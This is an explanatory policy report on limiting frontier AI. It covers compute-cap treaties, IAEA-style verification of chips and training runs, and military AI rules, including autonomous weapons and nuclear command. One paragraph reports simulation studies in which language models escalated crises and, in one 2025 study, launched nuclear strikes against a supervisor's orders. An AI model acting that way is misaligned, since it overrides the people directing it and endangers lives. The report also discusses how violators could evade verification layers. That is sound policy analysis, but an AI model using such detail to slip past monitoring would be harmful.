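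Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A member could also withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. MIRI wants twelve months' notice, during which the coalition would make sure the departing state could not build superintelligence. Finke is mainly worried about members falling behind an outsider, whereas MIRI's main concern is a member leaving to build superintelligence itself. Finke's shorter notice period is more likely to attract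 cautious governments, but it gives the other members much less time to react to a departure.

Efficiency gains would weaken a fixed compute cap over the five-year term. If efficiency tripled every year, compute would be 243 times as effective after five years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the final year could then match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, if the gains continued under the cap. Finke accepts that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development. The parties might have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep it as strict as it was when they signed, well before they could discuss relaxing it.

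### The gains that limits would delay

A long halt to AI development could delay cures, and people could die waiting for them. It could also leave many people poorer than they need to be, since Finke assumes that unrestricted AI would bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth. These harms are a stronger objection to a halt than the inconvenience of regulation for AI companies.

Supporters of limits can reply that much useful work would continue. Hospitals and firms could keep finding uses for existing models, and MIRI's agreement explicitly permits narrow scientific and medical systems, of which AlphaFold is an example. This reply is only partly convincing, because the agreement would prevent the development of a general model that could plan and run a whole research programme, and such a model might be far more useful to medicine than a collection of narrow tools.

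The other main reply is that the gains are worth delaying if the delay prevents a catastrophe. Suppose unrestricted AI would save five million lives a year, a figure invented for illustration, and a halt would postpone this by ten years, losing 50 million lives. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the halt would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points, even without counting future generations. This calculation shows why the two sides disagree so sharply. A halt that removes a tenth of a 10% risk is worthwhile, but one that removes all of a 0.1% risk is not.

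Some critics of a general halt would rather keep AI's benefits and use AI to build better defences. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain much cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while. These are good reasons not to rely on defences alone, but they do not show that a general halt is better than targeted limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

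A short slowdown would cause far fewer deaths. On the same invented figures, a six-month delay would cause 2.5 million deaths and would have to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.03 percentage points to offset them. But six months may be too short to solve any of the problems that made the delay seem necessary.

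## Checking that states keep to the limits

A limit on AI training will last only if each government has a good chance of catching the others when they break it. The IAEA has long done similar checks on nuclear material, to establish whether countries that use it in power stations are also diverting some of it to weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to establish whether countries that use computer chips for permitted work are also using some of them for training that breaks the limit.

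### How the IAEA checks a country

The country first declares its nuclear material by submitting an itemised list for each facility, showing the material's type, quantity, form and location, and any changes since the last report. It also submits each facility's design, and inspectors can visit during construction to make sure nobody adds hidden rooms or pipes.

The IAEA then calculates whether any material is missing:

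missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If inspectors find only 517 kg, someone may have taken the missing 3 kg, or the gap may come from small errors in weighing and sampling. The IAEA estimates that about 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. A 2% error on 520 kg would be more than that, so the measurements have to be very precise.

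Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. During a visit, they count items, check the seals and measure a sample of the material.

About once a year, the IAEA reaches a conclusion about the country as a whole by comparing what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports and tips from foreign governments. Krawec (2026) describes this process in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and thinks the cross-checking is what makes the system work, because a false report has to agree with the other two sources to go undetected.

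The narrowest conclusion the IAEA draws about a country is that its declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. A broader one adds that the IAEA found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The difference matters because Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were checking its declared material. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the IAEA could reach only the narrow conclusion for 46 countries without the protocol and for 60 others where it was still looking for undeclared activities.

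By mid-2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. But inspectors can work only where a government lets them in, and they have done no safeguards work in North Korea since April 2009.

### The same steps for chips

Most of these steps have a plausible equivalent for AI:

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Lists of material and facility designs | Lists of AI chips, data centres and the large jobs they run |
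| Accounting | Material that arrives, leaves and remains | Chips from factory to scrapyard, and the computing they do |
| Checks between visits | Seals and cameras | Cameras, tamper-evident enclosures and sensors attached to chips |
| Inspection | Counting items and measuring samples | Counting chips and repeating samples of the declared work |
| Other evidence | Open sources and tips from governments | The same, plus staff interviews and whistleblowers |
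| Conclusion | Declared material is in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared activity | Declared computing obeys the rules, with no sign of undeclared computing |

Counting is the verification method that carries over best to AI, because the chip supply chain is concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips use. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

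It is much harder to check what a chip is doing, because training a banned model leaves no physical trace on it. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to monitor how people use chips as well as who has them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the developer described it?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
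- Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Does anyone have large data centres that they have not declared?

A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. Suppose inspectors would catch a false description 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A state that knew this would build the hidden data centre, so the system's detection rate would be about 20%, and improving the 90% check would be a waste of money. This reasoning is approximate, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, because a state could also combine several small violations.

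### Krawec's review of 24 nuclear tools

Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI version of each. She asked how complex each version would be, whether one government or organisation could introduce it alone, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be ready within a year. Many IAEA tools measure nuclear material, so they don't transfer directly to chips or software. The three tools she discusses in most detail depend less on such measurements, but they differ greatly in how easily they could be adapted to AI.

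The IAEA's database of open-source information would be the easiest to adapt to AI. Twice a day, software collects news, scientific articles and social media posts, and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. An AI version could track model releases, patents and shipments of computing hardware. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from a government or a company.

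Voluntary reporting would need some adapting to work for AI. Some countries send the IAEA trade data they don't have to provide, or report more often than they must. For AI, the reports would come from companies, which already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec would like them to add incidents, outside audits and detailed results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. She rates this as only moderately feasible, because companies can stop reporting whenever they like.

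She gives a low rating to an inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the IAEA's itemised lists of nuclear material. No international body has the authority to demand one.

These ratings show how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would prove. A public database needs nobody's consent, but for the same reason it cannot show what happens inside a data centre. The hardware inventory has the lowest rating, yet inspectors could hardly enforce a compute limit without it. The obstacle is mainly political, since a company should already know which chips it owns and a treaty could create the missing authority.

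### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would help to answer all four questions, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | What it observes | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that the chip runs | Design features that the chip's owner cannot defeat, and put them in leading chips |
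| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | Build taps for the fastest connections, and software that compares the traffic with the declared work |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and other traces of activity | Build sensors, secure enclosures and better tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | Set up safe contacts, rewards and legal protection |
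| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies and accidental disclosures | Agree on the questions and on access to staff |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Little, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Security features inside chips would give the most precise evidence, but they are the furthest from being trustworthy. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the protections of leading chip companies. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

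Network taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can examine and that engineers can add to existing chips. However, they are less exact because they have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. A precise system might also need a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

Methods that rely on people need much less technology. Large AI projects involve many employees who could report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A government could still confine a violation to a small, loyal team, and this will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, if only to run the organisation and maintain the data centres.

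### Why six layers may protect less than they seem to

Suppose three layers miss a violation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

Together they catch 94% of violations, although the best of them catches only 70% alone.

That result depends heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose that in one case in five the violator uses a small, trusted team at an undeclared site, and that this defeats all three layers at once. For each layer to keep the same overall record, it must miss fewer of the remaining cases: 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The chance that all three miss a violation is now

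0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.25 × 0.125 ≈ 0.21

An inspectorate that tested each layer separately would not know whether the three together missed 6% of cases or 21%. At worst, if the three layers tended to miss the same cases, they would together miss 30%, the same share as the best layer alone.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some of them share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation stay loyal. Taps and sensors must be attached to chips, so they are no use at a site that inspectors have not found. A state that plans a violation will also look for such weaknesses, whereas the simple multiplication treats failures as chance events.

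The layers can also strengthen each other. Tampering with a chip's design would involve engineers and factory staff, any of whom might report it, so a good whistleblower programme makes the technical layers riskier to defeat.

### Accounting for computing time

Inspectors at a declared data centre could keep an account of computing much as the IAEA keeps one of plutonium. They would estimate how much work the chips did and subtract the work that the operator declared. The estimate is

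total compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used × time

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and running at 40% of that speed. Together they do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

At that rate the cluster reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 1,000 such chips reaches a hundredth of that, 10²⁴ FLOP, in the same time.

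Small errors in this account can hide a lot of computation. If inspectors overlook 1% of what the large cluster does in those 29 days, they miss 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit for a new model. If the operator reports using 40% of the chips' speed but uses 44%, the hidden work comes to 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times that limit. The same 1% error would be much less serious under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the operator would need almost eight years to hide enough work for a banned run.

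Baker and colleagues therefore think that taps and sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. MIRI's agreement can't tolerate this. It would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which is more reliable but much more intrusive.

### How small a cluster inspectors must find

The same arithmetic applies to hidden data centres. The chip in the example is about as fast as an Nvidia H100, the unit Koopmanschap and Barten use to estimate which sites an outsider could detect.

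| Chips | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Similar cooling to a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 79 years | Small enough for a shipping container |

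Satellites find large sites reasonably well. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their estimate of the smallest detectable size rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips or more.

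A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs gives inspectors a reasonable chance of catching violators. A violator would need about 8,000 chips to finish a run of that size within a year, which is close to the size of cluster that satellites find reliably. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator would need only 1,000 chips for a month or 100 chips for most of a year, and satellites are unlikely to detect either cluster. As algorithms improve, violators will need even fewer chips. MIRI's proposal would therefore require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

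Nobody could search all the buildings where such a cluster might be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An inspectorate of similar size could plausibly cover the data centres above 10 MW. But there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity.

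To monitor small clusters, inspectors would have to track the chips themselves. This is manageable for new chips because so few factories make them, but many existing chips are hard to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips. That number will probably grow until governments start tracking new chips.

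### Telling training from ordinary use

Finding a data centre does not show whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues would first distinguish the two, because their proposed agreement restricts training but allows continued use of existing models. Power readings can help, because training and ordinary use tend to draw power in different patterns, but they are too coarse to show whether a particular training run is allowed. The two are also becoming harder to tell apart, because a data centre that generates text for training may look much like one that serves customers.

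Inspectors could get better evidence by repeating some of the declared work. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on their own chips and check whether they got roughly the same result.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of a training run to detect false records. Suppose a developer has divided a run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 5% of them, and that repeating a false interval always exposes it. The chance that n random checks all miss is about 0.95ⁿ, so 60 checks, or 0.6% of the original work, have a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. If the developer has falsified just 1%, inspectors need about 300 checks, or 3% of the work, for the same chance. But a developer may be able to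 fake records that pass when inspectors repeat them, and researchers still need better tests for such fakes.

Inspectors also cannot find an undeclared job by repeating the declared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the developer's account and let them watch one connection instead of thousands of chips, but it would not help them find an undeclared data centre.

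### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Inspectors who copied a model's weights would have the model, and inspections can weaken a state's security in other ways, as Iraq's experience showed. The inspected state therefore needs a way to prove that it complied without revealing much else.

One method uses Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the inspectors supply an encrypted test. Only a program that both parties have examined in advance can read them, and the chip then signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The method depends on chip security that researchers have repeatedly broken, so rival states could not yet rely on it.

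Another method uses a small, separate group of computers, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors provide the machines and guard them against tampering. The inspected state controls the outer room, supervises the operators and checks everything that leaves. The cluster can take in a large amount of secret information but releases only a very short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

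A one-word answer protects secrets well, but if a test fails, inspectors will want to know why, and each further detail reveals something about the model. Human experts could investigate, but they would remember what they saw. AI auditors might be better because their memory could be erased afterwards, though it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. If the evidence remained ambiguous, inspectors could ask for an explanation, then for a closer inspection, and finally for a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

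Military data centres are the hardest to check. Exempting them would leave an obvious place for banned training, but including them would bring foreign inspectors close to intelligence and weapons work. States could be willing to disclose where these centres are, since Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A trusted cluster could in principle report only whether a military site had exceeded the training limit. But the armed forces would have to let somebody monitor their chips, and officers may reasonably suspect that any monitoring device could also be used to spy on them.

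### Scattered chips and small research projects

Developers can increasingly train a model across several sites. This makes searching for large buildings less useful, but inspectors could still track the chips, and a project spread across sites may involve more people who could report it. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which keeps inspectors out of small businesses and private homes.

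Research on better algorithms is even harder to monitor because it may need very few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which could indicate secret research.

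These checks might discourage a large, organised programme, but they are much less likely to detect a few researchers who test an idea without immediately using it in a monitored run. Research controls are therefore the hardest part of MIRI's agreement to verify.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. They suggest focusing verification on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before those models' abilities become cheap. This is more realistic than a permanent ban, but it provides little protection against dangers for which nobody has a defence.

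### What governments could do now

Governments could start with measures that need no new technology. They could protect whistleblowers, interview staff, make more use of satellite images and require companies to declare large computing clusters.

Governments could practise checking limits on AI by enforcing export controls on chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting foreign data centres by video and checking whether a buyer's declared use of chips fits its business. Officials could also audit how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. These audits would be new to export enforcement but would need only existing technology or legal arrangements.

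The United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, might try this. In November 2026 they agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Checks within this group would show whether the methods work, but not whether rivals will accept them. A seller can make inspection a condition of sale, but China would expect to inspect American data centres in return. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September include no verification.

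The technical layers will take much longer because engineers need to design secure chips, taps and sensors, and both sides then need to trust the factories that make them. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with small pilots, then having the best available hackers try to defeat the equipment, and mass-producing it only after that. Funding has been very small for work on this scale. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading design, enough to buy fewer than 140 of the chips that the design is meant to monitor, at $30,000 each. Donors had announced a further $2 million to $10 million for 2025, some of it for purposes other than verification.

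## Limiting military uses of AI

A cap on training would leave armed forces free to use the models they already have. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, in the American and Israeli war against Iran. Rules on military AI have to cover weapons that choose their own targets, software that helps people choose targets, and AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years and made a few short statements about nuclear decisions, but they hold no comparable talks on targeting software.

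### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain area within the next hour. The drone attacks when its software classifies a shape on its camera as a tank. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the drone could kill a farmer whom nobody chose as a target.

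People can control an armed drone at several points. Military lawyers and engineers can reject it if it fails its tests, and the commander can restrict the area, the time and the type of target before launch. An operator can watch the flight and call it off, or the rules can require someone to confirm each target before the drone fires. Control during the flight depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

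Many drones in Ukraine are borderline cases of autonomous weapons. According to Mother Jones, AI takes control of them for the last 500 metres of an attack, usually after a person has picked the target. This helps explain why experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in the field, but Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says killer robots are already here.

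### Software that proposes targets

Targeting software combines drone video, intercepted calls and other intelligence to list the people or buildings it classifies as military targets. An analyst reviews the list, an officer approves a strike, and a crew carries it out. The danger is that nobody notices when the list is wrong. Breaking Defense (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that mistakes a hospital for a military base, and a human still fires the weapon.

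These lists can be very long. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 would be about 245 a day, though a detected target is not necessarily attacked. In Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on one in the Guardian.

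Suppose, using invented figures, that one officer has to review 60 proposed targets an hour and 10% of them are mistakes. In a ten-hour shift, the officer sees 600 targets, including 60 mistakes. With a minute for each target, the officer might catch 20% of the mistakes and approve the other 48. If 15 officers shared the work, each would have 15 minutes per target, and together they might catch 80% of the mistakes and approve only 12. In both cases, the army could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every target.

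A rule that only requires an officer to approve targets proposed by software is too weak. The officer also needs enough time, some evidence that doesn't come from that software, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for the delay. An army could test whether its officers' review works by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many they reject.

Reviewing targets properly takes less work than the phrase "machine speed" implies. At 15 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take 250 hours, or 25 officers working ten-hour shifts. A large army has enough officers to do this for strikes it plans in advance, even if difficult cases take several times as long. There isn't time for such a review when a missile will hit a ship in twenty seconds, so a sensible rule would treat defence against incoming weapons differently.

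### AI in nuclear command

AI could do harm in nuclear command without controlling any weapon. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, computers and officers assess it, and a leader then has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A rule that only a human may order a launch covers only that final decision. If the software has wrongly reported that 200 missiles are on their way, the leader may have no good reason to doubt it.

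In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. Petrov could overrule the computer because he had other evidence. A useful rule would therefore require people to check the warning against independent sensors as well as make the final decision.

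*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the United States plans to connect nuclear command to a wider military network that uses AI to analyse incoming information. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were simulations with models that are now old, and no government is known to let a language model launch missiles, but the results are a good reason not to assume that an AI adviser will be cautious.

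### What the presidents said

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included a similar statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement does not cover the warnings that lead to such a decision. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, promising to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions.

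After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent described a much wider agreement between Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement would cover every drone strike, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and then leave thousands of autonomous weapons to fight it.

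China's account mentions neither version. It repeats Xi's general call for human control of AI but names no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima statement covers less, but it is firmer because both governments put it in writing.

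### Declarations on responsible use

Governments have also tried voluntary declarations. In February 2023, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. About as many countries endorsed a more detailed text at the Seoul summit in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

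The United States launched its own declaration at the Hague summit, which *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) describes. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, promising to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These are sensible practices for any army, but China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, so it does little to restrain the rivalries that worry people most.

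### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Each type of weapon has its own protocol, such as the 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

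In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group agreed on a text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting held the following week:

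- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system;
- confirmation that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons;
- a requirement for human judgement and control, so that their use complies with that law;
- measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will behave and what effects it will have;
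- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description depends on what a weapon can do. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, the chair said for the record on the group's last day that what the weapon was designed for is irrelevant. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have chosen themselves. The description would cover a drone that hunts for any tank, but it might not cover a drone sent against one particular column of tanks. Many of the Ukrainian drones would probably fall outside it for the same reason.

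The text on human control is also open to broad interpretation. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which suggests that decisions made before launch could be enough. Türkiye, which joined the consensus, said that the text does not require constant human control and creates no new legal obligations. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France said that several subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission.

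The Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK. The conference ended early on 21 November. Anews reports that it gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. Antena 3 points out that the group must draft the instrument "by consensus", so Russia will have the same veto in 2028.

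### Who wanted more, and who refused

Most governments wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but fewer were ready to start negotiating one. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that favour a binding treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate and accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress.

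The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, but Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Reports on France and Germany conflict. Antena 3 lists both as opponents of a binding law, while IBTimes UK reports that they called for a strict timetable to negotiate one. France's statement in September fits the IBTimes UK report better, because the French delegate said the new mandate could be for negotiations, while offering to compromise.

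Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the November talks in bad faith, whereas the American delegation had looked for a compromise.

The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian report based on one in Newsweek, summarises the US reasons. The United States argues that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and it does not think anyone has shown that they are inherently indiscriminate. It also argues that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, that such rules avoid creating a separate legal system for the countries that ratify one, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

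A weapon that can recognise a school bus and avoid it would be better than an unguided shell, and if software made fewer mistakes than tired soldiers, requiring human approval could lead to more deaths. But outsiders can't check how often the software makes mistakes while armies keep their test results secret, and one software fault could affect thousands of weapons at once. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, but governments disagree about how much human control it requires. Non-binding rules would also be easier to abandon in a war than binding ones.

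Supporters of a treaty have other options if talks over the next two years fail. Panama suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, though that conference might still need everyone's agreement to adopt one. Willing states could also negotiate outside the convention. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned that this would divide the effort, and India opposes parallel sets of rules.

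### Landmines and chemical weapons

Supporters of a landmine ban negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) after its members agreed in 1996 only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty bans mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them, but allows those meant for vehicles. This definition works well because it describes a physical trigger that an engineer can examine.

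Most countries also gave up little by joining the mine ban. Many armies could manage without mines, which went on killing farmers and children for decades after a war. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew because they thought they might need mines again.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 regulates a dual-use technology. Factories have ordinary uses for chlorine and other poisons, so the treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose. It bans a toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. The definition covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, and inspectors can compare a factory's stocks and equipment with its stated business.

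Armies had less to lose from the Chemical Weapons Convention than from most weapons bans, because gas drifts with the wind, slows down the attacker's own troops and is much less effective against soldiers with masks. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gives the chemical industry a reason to want its government to join. Nearly every state has joined, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

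Autonomous weapons are fairly easy to define on paper, but they are becoming more useful to armies each year. A ban on all of them would require a country under attack to give up drones that still work when the enemy jams its radios, and many governments would refuse.

A narrower ban has better prospects. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a house that fighters are using. This would prohibit the weapons whose use depends most on judging context, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender, while still letting armies use autonomous weapons to defend themselves against missiles and vehicles. Accepting the ban would still be a real sacrifice, because drones have become an important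 weapon against infantry.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors have relied on things they can measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No similar measurement exists for AI, and researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to convince all the experts, let alone a rival government.

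Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because a software update could let a drone attack without an operator's approval. An inspector who read the drone's code might learn how to defeat it, and would still not know which version the army would install in wartime. Türkiye has put on record that nothing in the September text requires states to share source code. Records of human approvals could help investigators after an attack, but the army that made them could falsify them. Even accurate records would not show whether an officer had considered each target carefully or approved one every minute.

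Some limits could apply to hardware. One rule could restrict how long an autonomous weapon may search for a target, and inspectors could estimate how long it is able to search from its battery or fuel tank. Another could require a working radio receiver, without which nobody can call off an attack. Neither rule would prove that a person was in control, but both would make the least controllable weapons easier to recognise.

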